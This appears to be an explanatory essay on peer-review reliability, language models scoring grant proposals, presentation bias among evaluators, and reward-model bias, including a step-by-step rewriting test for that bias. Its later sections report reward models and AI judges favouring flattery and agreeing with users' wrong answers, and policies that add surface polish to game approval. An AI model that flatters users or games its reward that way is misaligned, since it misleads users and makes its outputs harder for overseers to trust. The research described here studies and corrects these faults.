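If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, a perfect predictor correlates at √0.24, or 0.49, with one reviewer. This agreement ceiling is higher than 0.24 because only one of the two scores being compared contains error. Against an average of several reviewers' scores, the ceiling is the square root of the average's reliability. For three reviewers, the reliability is 0.49 and the ceiling is 0.70.

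A correlation is easier to interpret as the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order:

share of pairs ordered alike = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is any correlation, and the formula is equivalent to the earlier 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. It assumes that the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution and contain no ties. The table uses a single-rater reliability of 0.24. "One more reviewer" is a new human reviewer whose score researchers compare with the average of the others.

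| Reviews averaged | Reliability | Correlation with the average: perfect predictor | Correlation with the average: one more reviewer | Pairs ordered alike: perfect predictor | Pairs ordered alike: one more reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 66% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 75% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 79% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 84% | 64% |
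| 13 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 85% | 64% |

A model that orders 64% of pairs of applications the way a single reviewer does is therefore close to the best possible accuracy, though 64% may sound mediocre. It would also agree with that reviewer more often than a second reviewer would, even though it would not judge applications better than people do.

The normality assumption matters more for preference pairs. OpenAI's training annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs. Under this assumption, a model could match at most about 80% of a single annotator's labels. But other patterns of disagreement produce the same agreement rate with different ceilings. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them agree 73% of the time, and a model that always picks the majority's answer matches 84% of labels. If they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on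 the rest, two of them still agree 73% of the time, but no model can match more than 73% of labels. Locating the ceiling between 73% and 84% requires several labels per pair for at least a sample of pairs.

The ceiling can be very low when both answers come from the same strong model. In the earlier example, where annotators agreed on 53% of such pairs, a perfect predictor of the consensus would match a single annotator's label only 60% of the time.

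Unreliable labels also make it hard to tell good reward models from bad ones. Suppose one model correlates with the consensus at 0.9 and another at 0.8. If the test set uses single labels with r = 0.24, the models agree with the labels on 65% and 63% of pairs. If it uses the average of 13 labels, they agree on 80% and 75%. Repeated labels are therefore most valuable in a test set. For training data, the same budget may be better spent on one label for each of many pairs, because the model averages out random errors across similar pairs.

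All of this applies to models that give each work a single score. If evaluators disagree in systematic ways, a model that predicts each evaluator's judgments separately can exceed the ceiling.

### Language models as grant reviewers

Thelwall and colleagues tested six models that anyone can download and run on the 2,267 UK applications. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B. The team gave it each application ten times with varied instructions and averaged its scores. These averages correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Most applications had between two and six reviews. If three is typical, one more human reviewer's scores would have correlated with the reviewers' averages at about 0.34, and a perfect predictor's at 0.70.

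Dividing 0.26 by that ceiling gives an estimated correlation of about 0.38 between the model and the consensus. A human reviewer's correlation with the consensus is 0.49. Dividing the model's correlation with individual reviewers, 0.186, by 0.49 also gives 0.38, so the simple model of scores fits these data well. Squaring the correlations with the consensus gives the share of variance in common with it, 14% for the model and 24% for the reviewer. The ratio of shared to unshared variance is then 0.14/0.86, or about 0.16, for the model and 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32, for the reviewer. By that measure, adding the model to a panel is worth about half a reviewer, if its errors are independent of the reviewers' and the funder weights its score accordingly.

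Using a different statistic, Thelwall's team estimated that the model would pick the application with the higher average reviewer score from a pair 57–61% of the time, depending on the funding call. The formula gives 58% for a correlation of 0.26.

The model read only the sections on the project's vision and approach. Forscher's reviewers agreed most about the investigator. If the UK reviewers did too, the model lacked the information most useful for predicting their scores.

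The model's scores were less closely correlated with those of the panellists who scored the shortlisted applications. Its average correlation with one panellist was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panellists. Some of that gap may be because the panellists had read the reviews and the model had not.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compares language models' scores with experts' scores on 142 publicly available applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The average correlation across models and types of input was 0.22. The highest, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27B when it saw only titles and summaries, and giving it the full text lowered the correlation to 0.24. For the 26 applications scored by two expert panels, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, with a wide 95% interval (0.32 to 0.81) because there were so few cases.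 Because the models did about as well without the main text, Sandström and Thelwall call the predictions "pattern-based guesses". A model that has not seen the methods may still base its scores on topics that reviewers tend to like.

Both studies used medium-sized open models, which funders can run on their own computers to keep applications confidential. The studies do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

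Studies of commercial models don't settle that question either. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of proposals for experiments at a US neutron source. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into a ranking. Ranking 50 proposals this way takes 1,225 comparisons and would cost less than $6 at their estimated $0.0046 per comparison. The correlation with the human ranking varied from about 0.2 to 0.8 between rounds and was typically around 0.6.

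That is much higher than in the UK and Swedish studies, but the method inflates it. Ding's team broke ties in the human ranking with the model's score and ties in the model's ranking with the human score, so tied proposals counted as agreement. When they compared both rankings with later publications, the model did no worse than the human reviewers, but neither ranking clearly separated the accepted proposals that led to publications from those that did not.

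Similar scores do not show that a model and human evaluators prefer the same proposals. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had people and language models score and rank 70 one-page research proposals from student teams. Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human scores, but it still differed substantially from people on which proposals were better. *FundingClaw* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing grant proposals, used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge. It validated the judge by comparing the model's average score on each of six criteria with the human experts' average, and the averages were close. Two judges can have identical averages and still rank the proposals in opposite orders, so this comparison does not show whether the model can choose between proposals as experts do.

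### Discussion, training and ranking

Adding reviewers is expensive, so funders have tried to get more reliable scores from the ones they have, for example by letting them discuss applications. Snell quotes an earlier Canadian study in which committee discussion added nothing to the fairness or effectiveness of reviewers' preliminary scores. In his own competition, about 70% of final scores matched the preliminary ones. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that any rise in agreement after a meeting may come from reviewers deferring to authority or anchoring on the first opinion.

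Such influence also reduces the benefit of averaging. Suppose three reviewers' errors correlate at 0.5 after a discussion because each has adopted some of the others' mistakes. The error left in their average is then 2E/3 instead of E/3, the same as for 1.5 independent reviewers. With r = 0.24, the reliability of the average falls from 0.49 to 0.32, even though the scores look more consistent. Discussion can still help if it corrects enough misreadings to make up for this, but we can't tell from within-panel agreement whether it has.

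Training aims to give reviewers a common understanding of the scale. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed a short video on scoring to some of the 75 public health professors in their experiment. Reliability was 0.89 among those who saw it and 0.61 among those who did not. But the professors were scoring short descriptions that matched particular points on NIH's scale, so each had a correct answer. The video taught them what a score means, which is only part of judging a real proposal. Testing whether annotators can apply the instructions to clear-cut examples has the same limitation.

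*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial on real applications at the Foundation Dam. Nineteen reviewers received two reports comparing their own scoring with the whole committee's, one before the review period and one during it. A control group of 23 received a single report with general statistics. Between 2017 and 2018, the average gap between two reviewers' scores on a ten-point scale fell from 2.2 to 1.9 with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. The two changes did not differ significantly.

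Over the year, the reliability of the average of three reviews did rise, from 0.334 to 0.428 across all the proposals submitted. By the Spearman-Brown formula, single-rater reliability went from 0.14 to 0.20, and matching that gain by adding reviewers would have taken about four and a half per proposal instead of three. But no group went without feedback, so the improvement could have come from reviewers' growing experience or from a different set of proposals. Individual reports also seem unlikely to help much, because they mostly describe how harsh or lenient each reviewer is, and severity explained very little of the disagreement at the four Norwegian funders. A Cochrane review that Hesselberg's team cites in the 2026 study found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training, for grants and journals combined, and no clear evidence that any method works.

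Another option is to have reviewers score every proposal and then rank their favourites, as *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) describes. A statistical model, the Mallows-Binomial, combines the scores and rankings to give each proposal a value between 0 and 1, where lower is better. In the model, scores vary randomly around that value, and a ranking is less probable the further it departs from the order of the values.

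In one of their invented examples, 16 judges score three proposals from 0 to 4, with 0 the best. Half give scores of 0, 0 and 3, and the other half give 1, 1 and 3, so the first two proposals tie at an average of 0.5. But all 16 rank the first proposal above the second. The combined model gives the two almost equal values but puts the first ahead, so a funder learns that the order is clear and the difference is small.

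The team also tried the method on a real panel of 12 reviewers and 28 proposals, where reviewers ranked their top six. The rankings broke two ties, but a third remained because reviewers were evenly divided. Adding the rankings also cut the estimated probability that the leading proposal was truly first from 99.7%, with ratings alone, to 57.6%.

This does not establish that ranking improves reliability, since no second panel repeated the exercise. The reviewers also saw the panel's average scores before they ranked, so the rankings were not independent evidence. A second judgment from the same person also repeats that person's fixed preferences. In the earlier example, quality has a variance of 1 and reviewers' errors have a variance of 2, of which 1.5 is pattern and 0.5 is occasion. With those values, asking one reviewer twice raises reliability from 0.33 to 0.36, while asking a second reviewer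 raises it to 0.50.

### Reaching the ceiling by learning shared bias

None of these methods separates quality from shared bias, because V contains both. Suppose each makes up half of V, so that with r = 0.24 quality accounts for 12% of the variance in a single review and shared bias for another 12%. Three models can then look very different in tests against reviewers' scores:

| What the model predicts perfectly | Correlation with one reviewer | Pairs ordered as one reviewer orders them | Correlation with quality |
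|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.49 | 66% | 0.71 |
| Quality alone | 0.35 | 61% | 1.00 |
| Shared bias alone | 0.35 | 61% | 0 |

The model that reaches the ceiling, the consensus model, has learned the bias along with the quality. A developer who chose by test accuracy would prefer it to the quality model, which measures quality perfectly, and could not distinguish the quality model from one that has learned only bias. More labels make the mistake of choosing the consensus model look better supported. Against the average of 13 reviewers, the consensus model orders 85% of pairs correctly and the quality model 72%.

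Reward model training has a similar effect. If most evaluators like confident wording, a model lowers its loss by scoring it higher. The model may learn this before it learns to detect errors, because tone is visible in every answer, while checking a claim can take specialist knowledge.

Language models used as evaluators can add their own shared biases. In the Swedish study, scores from different models correlated with each other at 0.34 on average, but with the experts' scores at only 0.22. If all models had those average correlations, averaging more models' scores would raise the correlation with the experts' scores to at most 0.22/√0.34, or 0.38. A perfect predictor of the experts' consensus would reach about 0.79, judging by how closely the two expert panels agreed. So two large panels of such models would agree almost perfectly with each other but much less with the experts, and a reward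 model trained on their labels would learn what the models have in common.

Chen and colleagues found a possible example of such a bias. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to proposals that students had written with AI help than to those written without it, while human reviewers scored the two groups about the same. Teams with and without AI help worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so the model may have been responding to the questions instead of the AI's contribution. Either way, its scores reflected something that the human reviewers' scores did not.

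## Testing whether presentation changes approval

Researchers cannot separate quality from shared bias using scores alone, but they can test for bias from presentation. They change the wording, length or format of a piece of work, keep its substance the same and see whether evaluators score it differently. Most research on grant proposals has instead compared proposals from different applicants, which differ in substance as well as style. Scientists who write carefully may also design their experiments carefully, so their proposals could score well even if the writing had no effect on reviewers.

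### Promotional words and writing style

In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in 9,096 medical applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and 2,439 NIH applications from Northwestern University. Earlier researchers had compiled the list and checked that a neutral synonym could replace each word without changing the information in the sentence.

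Promotional words made up 0.93% of the text in funded NIH applications and 0.89% in rejected ones, a difference of only two words in a 5,000-word proposal. After the team adjusted for the applicant's record, gender and other characteristics, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 1.51 times the odds of funding at NIH (95% interval 1.10 to 2.11) and 1.47 times the odds at the foundation (1.25 to 1.71). But a full percentage point is a large change, because the average was about 1% and the standard deviation 0.4 points. The foundation's figure implies that the chance of funding rises from 17.4% to about 19.7% for a proposal one standard deviation above average.

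The youngest applicants used about 50% more promotional words than the oldest, and applicants who requested more money also used more of them. Qiu's team could adjust for age and budget, but not for how exciting an idea was or whether a professional grant writer had helped. They call for causal studies to find out why promotional words are associated with funding.

In *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* (2022), Peter van den Besselaar and Charlie Mom examined style more broadly in 2,532 applications for European Research Council grants to early-career scientists. They found that it explained a moderate share of the variation in scores. According to Times Higher Education's *How to write a grant application?* (2022), longer sentences, more jargon and a stronger narrative were all associated with higher scores. These features predicted success only in the first of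 two stages, which about a quarter of applications pass. Van den Besselaar suggests that the specialists who review the remaining applications may be willing to spend more time on text they find difficult. Range restriction could produce the same pattern, since the second stage compares only applications that have already done well.

### Proposals written with AI help

Language models have made fluent proposals much easier to write. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied confidential NIH and NSF submissions from two US universities, along with all publicly released awards from both agencies. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) counts 5,700 submissions and 131,000 awards. To estimate how much of each abstract a language model had modified, the researchers compared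 the abstract's vocabulary with that of 2021 abstracts and of GPT-3.5 rewrites of them.

At NIH, an increase in AI involvement from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a funding probability about 4 percentage points higher. At NSF, the team found no significant association. At both agencies, abstracts with more AI involvement were closer in meaning to projects the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, the same increase in AI involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH.

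The analysis compares each scientist's proposals with that scientist's other proposals, so stable differences in talent cannot explain the results, but changes in effort could. For example, a scientist might use AI most heavily on the application she cares about most, and that application might also have the best preliminary data. Qian and colleagues therefore describe the results as associations, not effects. The difference between the agencies is also uncertain, because a statistically significant estimate and a non-significant one can be close in size.

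AI use is hard to measure. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public funder. By 2026 it had fallen well below its peak at NSF and the UK funder but was still rising at NIH. The declines may mean that scientists are using AI less, that newer models overuse different words, or that writers have learned to delete the words associated with AI. Qian's method, which compares abstracts with GPT-3.5's vocabulary, could miss some AI use for either of the last two reasons.

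Even a perfect measure of AI use would not isolate the effect of presentation. When Qian's team had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 while keeping their scientific content fixed, the abstracts' distinctiveness hardly changed. The lower distinctiveness of AI-assisted proposals therefore seems to come from their ideas and not just their wording. NIH reviewers may have liked smoother prose, more familiar projects or both.

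### Editing papers without changing their content

In *Writing matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), two professional editors together spent about six hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Thirty economists then each judged ten papers, five original and five edited. No economist saw both versions of a paper or knew that any had been edited, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

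The team told the editors not to change the content, and the editors lacked the expertise to improve the economics. The students checked that the new versions kept the original meaning. Feld, the only academic economist on the team, took no part in the editing and confirmed afterwards that the students had not changed the content themselves.

Economists rated the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations higher in overall quality (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.39). They also gave a higher chance of accepting the edited papers for a conference, up 8.4 percentage points from about 59%, and a higher chance of publication in a good journal, up 4.1 points from about 33%. The effect on quality was larger for papers that had been badly written (0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the others), but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

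An effect of 0.20 is small for one reader. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen edited paper would be rated higher than a randomly chosen original about 56% of the time. Averaging ratings does not remove the effect, because most readers share the preference for edited papers. If the economists' single-rater reliability was 0.24, as it was among UK grant reviewers, the edited paper would have the higher average rating from a very large panel about 61% of the time. A reward model that predicted the panel's average would favor edited papers to the same degree.

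The experiment also shows why correlations are a poor guide to the direction of an effect. European applications with longer sentences and more jargon scored higher, but ratings went up when Feld's editors made introductions easier to read. Complicated prose may accompany sophisticated research without raising its scores. However, the two studies covered different fields and kinds of document. Feld and colleagues also cite an older experiment with four management papers, in which clearer conclusions lowered ratings.

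The median economist spent 4.5 minutes on each paper, so an editor who moved the main finding to the front may have helped readers notice a real strength. A grant panel with more time might depend less on this help. Two of the three authors work for the editing company, which gives them an interest in the result, but the team registered the design in advance and published its data.

### Withholding the proposal

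The Dutch Research Council tested a more drastic change in 2018. In its competition for €800,000 awards to individual researchers in the social sciences and humanities, it recruited 41 "shadow" panellists, whose scores did not affect funding, to score the same 182 applications as the 58 regular panellists. All the shadow panellists saw the applicants' CVs, but a random half saw the full proposals and the other half saw only a one-paragraph summary of the research. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt analysed the results in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (2024).

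A shadow panellist and a regular panellist ranked pairs of applications in the same order 58.9% of the time when both had read the full proposals, and 55.2% of the time when only the regular panellist had. The 3.7-point difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

That result is weak evidence that the text does not matter. A p-value of 0.43 for a difference of 3.7 points implies a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point drop in agreement to a 13-point rise. Panellists who ranked applications by coin toss would have agreed with the regular panel on 50% of pairs, 8.9 points below the 58.9%, and the experiment would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting that difference. Simsek and colleagues acknowledge the limited statistical power. One cause is low agreement among the panellists who read everything, since 58.9% corresponds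 to a correlation of only 0.28.

Agreement between readers is also an indirect measure of whether rankings change. If the full proposal made one reader more enthusiastic about an application and another more doubtful, both would rank it differently than they would have from the summary, but they would not agree more often.

The panellists may have relied on the CV. When two panellists had both read the full text, they agreed on 59.7% of pairs when scoring the researcher but only 53.4% when scoring the proposed research (correlations of about 0.30 and 0.11). Those without the text still had to score the research, and they could have assumed that a strong researcher had written a strong proposal. Simsek's team notes that evaluators often fall back on status when quality is hard to judge, and that CVs may matter more in competitions for individual awards.

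The Dutch panellists may also have needed only the summary, as the language models seemed to in Sandström and Thelwall's Swedish study. All the panellists saw the summary, so the experiment cannot show how much its wording mattered. The experiment also covered only the first round, before outside experts read the proposals.

People who label AI outputs usually have no CV to consult, so if they cannot easily check a claim, they can judge it only by cues in the answer itself, such as its length, layout and tone.

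### Whether presentation is bias or information

A reviewer who responds to wording may be right to do so. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) looked at 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which overlap with those in Qiu's study. Proposals with more promotional words scored higher on innovativeness, which the team measured by how unusual the combinations of cited work were. Funded projects whose proposals had more of these words later produced papers in journals with higher average citation rates. The team concludes that promotional language can help convey the merits of new ideas.

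Other researchers warn that hype can undermine objective evaluation of evidence (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025). Their paper, *Hype or not?*, defines hype as hyperbolic or subjective language that authors use to glamorise or exaggerate their research. Millar also led the work that produced the word list.

The share of promotional words in a proposal is only weakly linked to its innovativeness, so it gives a reviewer little information about how novel the proposal is. Each additional percentage point of promotional words went with an innovativeness score 1.4 points higher, so a typical difference of 0.4 percentage points predicts a score about 0.6 points higher. By comparison, half of all proposals were more than 6 points away from the median score.

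In the same data, Peng and colleagues found no significant link between a proposal's innovativeness and its funding. If reviewers did not reward novelty, promotional words are unlikely to have helped proposals win funding by making their novelty easier to notice. Reviewers may have rewarded projects that sounded new, or promotional words may be more common in proposals with some other strength that the citation measure misses.

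The journal results do not settle the question either, because journals also select papers by approval. Citations have a similar weakness. *Style Content Success of Ideas* (2016) found that, in nearly 30,000 academic articles, words such as "and" and "the", which reflect style and carry almost no content, accounted for 4–11% of the explained variation in impact.

In an experiment without reviewers, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and had a language model rate how positive the sentences were. With every promotional word replaced, about nine in ten NIH and NSF proposals were rated less positive. This confirms that the words sound positive, but not that they change funding decisions. When the team used both the positivity rating and the share of promotional words to predict funding, only the share of promotional words remained significant. If reviewers had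 been responding to a positive tone, including the rating should have weakened the link between promotional words and funding, unless the rating measured tone too imprecisely.

The dispute involves two quantities. The first, w, is how much a cue raises the score when the substance is fixed. The second, b, is how much average quality rises with the cue among works that otherwise look the same to the evaluator. A presentation effect is unjustified to the extent that w exceeds b. Editing experiments like Feld's measure w, but estimating b requires a record of how the work turned out. Peng's figures are a rough attempt to estimate b, using innovativeness and journal rank as proxies for quality.

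Clear writing can also be part of quality. An unclear grant proposal may still lead to good research, but an unclear chatbot answer is worse because the text is what the user receives. Developers therefore can't treat every preference for well-organised answers as a bias to remove.

### What happens when a cue becomes cheap

The value of b depends on who can produce the cue. Suppose half of all proposals are strong, and that 80% of strong proposals and 30% of weak ones are polished. A polished proposal then has a 73% chance of being strong (0.8/(0.8 + 0.3)), and an unpolished one has a 22% chance, so a busy reviewer would be right to take polish into account.

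Now suppose a free tool can polish any text, and half of the applicants with unpolished proposals use it. Then 90% of strong proposals and 65% of weak ones are polished, and a polished proposal is strong only 58% of the time. Once everyone uses the tool, that figure falls to 50%, and polish no longer helps distinguish strong proposals from weak ones. Polish can even become a sign of weakness. If strong applicants keep writing as before but weak ones use the tool until 95% of their proposals are polished, a polished proposal is strong 46% of the time and an unpolished one 80%.

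The labour market provides evidence of this decline. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online work platform that gave some users an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool's introduction, letters matched job posts more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead, and experienced employers changed most. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform, Freelancer.com, to simulate a market in which written applications had no value as a signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

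In research papers, the relationship between complex or promotional writing and approval may already have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the Era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review). More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Promotional language showed the same reversal. The pattern also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

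Kusumegi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that complex language disguises weak research. But they measured quality by peer reviewers' decisions, so reviewers who recognised and disliked AI-written prose could produce the same result. The study also relied on an imperfect detector of AI-written text and could not establish cause.

People do not always adjust when a cue becomes easier to produce. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that readers still form overly positive impressions of people from their written messages, even though AI writing tools are now common. In research funding, *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) predicts an arms race in surface quality if evaluation keeps rewarding polish that no longer indicates competence.

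A reward model cannot adjust until developers retrain it. Suppose headings and a confident tone went with better answers in its training data, so that w equalled b. The policy then learns to add both to every answer, good or bad. That brings b close to zero, but the reward model keeps adding w to the score.

### What reward models respond to

Preference data have the same weakness as the grant correlations, because the answer a person chose usually differs from the rejected one in many ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training pairs behind several widely used reward models. When only one answer used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Some of those answers may have won because they were more complete or more accurate, and training a model on such pairs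 does not separate the features that led to the choice from those that accompanied them.

To separate the features, the team had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, three commercial language models judged the same pairs, and people compared the two versions, with three votes per pair. On average across the five features, people slightly preferred the version with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of it and being chosen), while a strong reward model preferred the version with more (+0.36).

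The gap between the models' preferences and people's varied by feature. The reward models liked lists about as much as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On flattery, the reward models' preferences were close to people's, but the commercial models chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

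A reward model can often disagree with the human majority even if it has learned people's preferences perfectly. Suppose people prefer the list version by 55 to 45 on every pair. A perfect model would score the list slightly higher every time, but the majority of three human votes would favor it in only about 57% of pairs. The model would therefore seem to have an extreme bias toward lists and would disagree with the human majority on about 43% of pairs, more than the 39% average that Bharadwaj and colleagues reported. Disagreement rates above 50% can't arise this way except by chance, so the findings on jargon and vagueness are stronger evidence of a fault than the average is.

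To test whether agreeing with the user raises approval, researchers can use questions with known answers, which avoids noisy human votes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave reward models multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong suggestion. The table shows how often each model favored the wrong suggestion on questions it had otherwise judged correctly.

| Reward model | School mathematics | General knowledge (MMLU) |
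|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% |

The best of these models still gave in on at least a fifth of the questions in both sets. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar problem with open-ended answers. For a substantial share of requests containing a misconception, reward models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake.

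The labels are one possible source of this tendency. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Clear instructions may not prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI labeller chose between answers using a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those choices was a weighted sum of named behaviours, and its weight on sycophancy was still positive. Because the weights were visible, the researchers could refit the model with a rule that no undesirable behaviour may raise the reward.

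Researchers have less often compared the effect of confident wording directly with human labels. Bharadwaj's team did not test it. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists overconfidence among the biases that other researchers have found in reward models, and *BiasReducer* (2026) uses test pairs on assertiveness.

### Running a rewriting test

A developer can apply the same method to any reward model. Suppose the question is whether the model favours bulleted lists.

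1. Collect a few hundred prose answers from the current policy, on requests like those that users send.

2. Have a language model turn each answer into a list and change nothing else. Then have it turn the list back into prose, and compare the list with this second prose version instead of the original. A rewriter may also correct typos or substitute its own favourite words, and a comparison with the original would count those changes as an effect of the list. *RATE* (2024), which introduced this double rewriting, found that it gave significantly different estimates from a single rewrite.

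3. Check that the substance is unchanged. Have people who don't know the purpose of the test write down the claims in each version, and drop any pair whose claims differ. On specialised subjects the checker needs to know the field, as Feld's students did.

4. Show both versions to human evaluators in random order and collect several votes per pair. This matches how developers collect preference labels, but it draws attention to the one thing that differs. Giving each version to separate readers, as Feld's team did, avoids that but requires more people.

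5. Score both versions with the reward model, and convert each difference in reward into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula.

6. Compare the model's average probability of preferring the list with the share of individual human votes for it. In the earlier example both would be 55%, so a model that had learned people's taste exactly would pass.

The third step is easy to get wrong, as Bharadwaj's examples show. In one, the short answer is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training and cortisol. Someone who prefers the longer version may want the extra information rather than the extra length. The step is even harder for vagueness. Making a claim less specific removes some of its content, so a preference for vague answers is a fault but not purely a presentation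 effect.

With 100 pairs and one vote on each, the human share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and halving it takes about 400 pairs. The invented results below show how to interpret the comparison.

| Human votes for the list | Model's average probability | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Lists affect neither |
| 62% | 62% | The model has learned a preference that people have |
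| 50% | 70% | The model has added a preference that people lack |
| 62% | 50% | The model has missed a preference that people have |

More varied training pairs may fix the third case, since the model probably relies on a feature that accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. In the second case, the model's predictions match its labels, so collecting more labels will not help. The developer has to decide whether lists serve users, which requires evidence beyond approval.

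A developer can run an easier check on existing votes, without rewriting anything. *BiasReducer* searched a large collection of human votes for pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length will get these pairs wrong. But a model that always favoured the shorter answer would get them all right, so the developer also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer one.

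Developers should test several features together and repeat the tests after any correction. Bharadwaj's team retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar problem with two methods of reducing length bias. Both weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on requests for which people wanted the longer answer.

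## Testing whether review scores predict what funded projects produce

Tests that rewrite a piece of work can show what evaluators respond to, but not whether their approval predicts how the work turns out. Checking that requires a record of results, and the largest one for grants comes from NIH. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha used it in *Big names or big ideas* (2015) to study 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints the paper with notes.

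Li and Agha left out rejected applications because funding itself helps scientists publish, so comparing funded and rejected applicants would mix the effect of the money with the reviewers' ability to predict output. The average percentile among the funded grants was 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points. The table shows how much less a grant produced, on average, when its percentile was one standard deviation worse.

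| What the comparison holds constant | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Study section, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| The same, plus the applicant's publication record | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| All of these, plus degrees, career stage, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

With nothing held constant, the figures show how well the score predicts output for any reason, including reasons unrelated to reviewers' judgment. Some fields publish more than others, and older grants had longer to collect citations. Comparing grants from the same study section and year removes those differences. Adding the applicant's record then tests whether reviewers know anything that a reader could not get from the CV, and about three quarters of the citation difference remained. A funder deciding whether to trust its scores needs the comparison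 within study section and year. The last row is more useful for deciding whether to pay for reviewers at all, since the funder could rank applicants by past citations for almost nothing.

Scores were most informative among the best-scored grants. With the applicant's record and field held constant, a grant with a percentile near 0 (the best score) produced 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than a grant near the 10th percentile. That gap is large, since the average grant produced only about 0.05 such papers. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was 0.0004. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy is still unimpressed. He thinks very accurate reviewers might have found top proposals to be ten times as likely as average ones to produce a hit, rather than twice as likely.

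### The same grants analysed again

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because by then NIH rarely funded grants with worse scores. Each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, but the percentile explained only 0.78% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% never received a citation.

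They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better percentile than one from the less-cited half. It was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. They concluded that reviewers can pick out the top 2% or so but cannot usefully rank the rest, and suggested that NIH might as well choose among the top 20% by lottery or by programme priorities.

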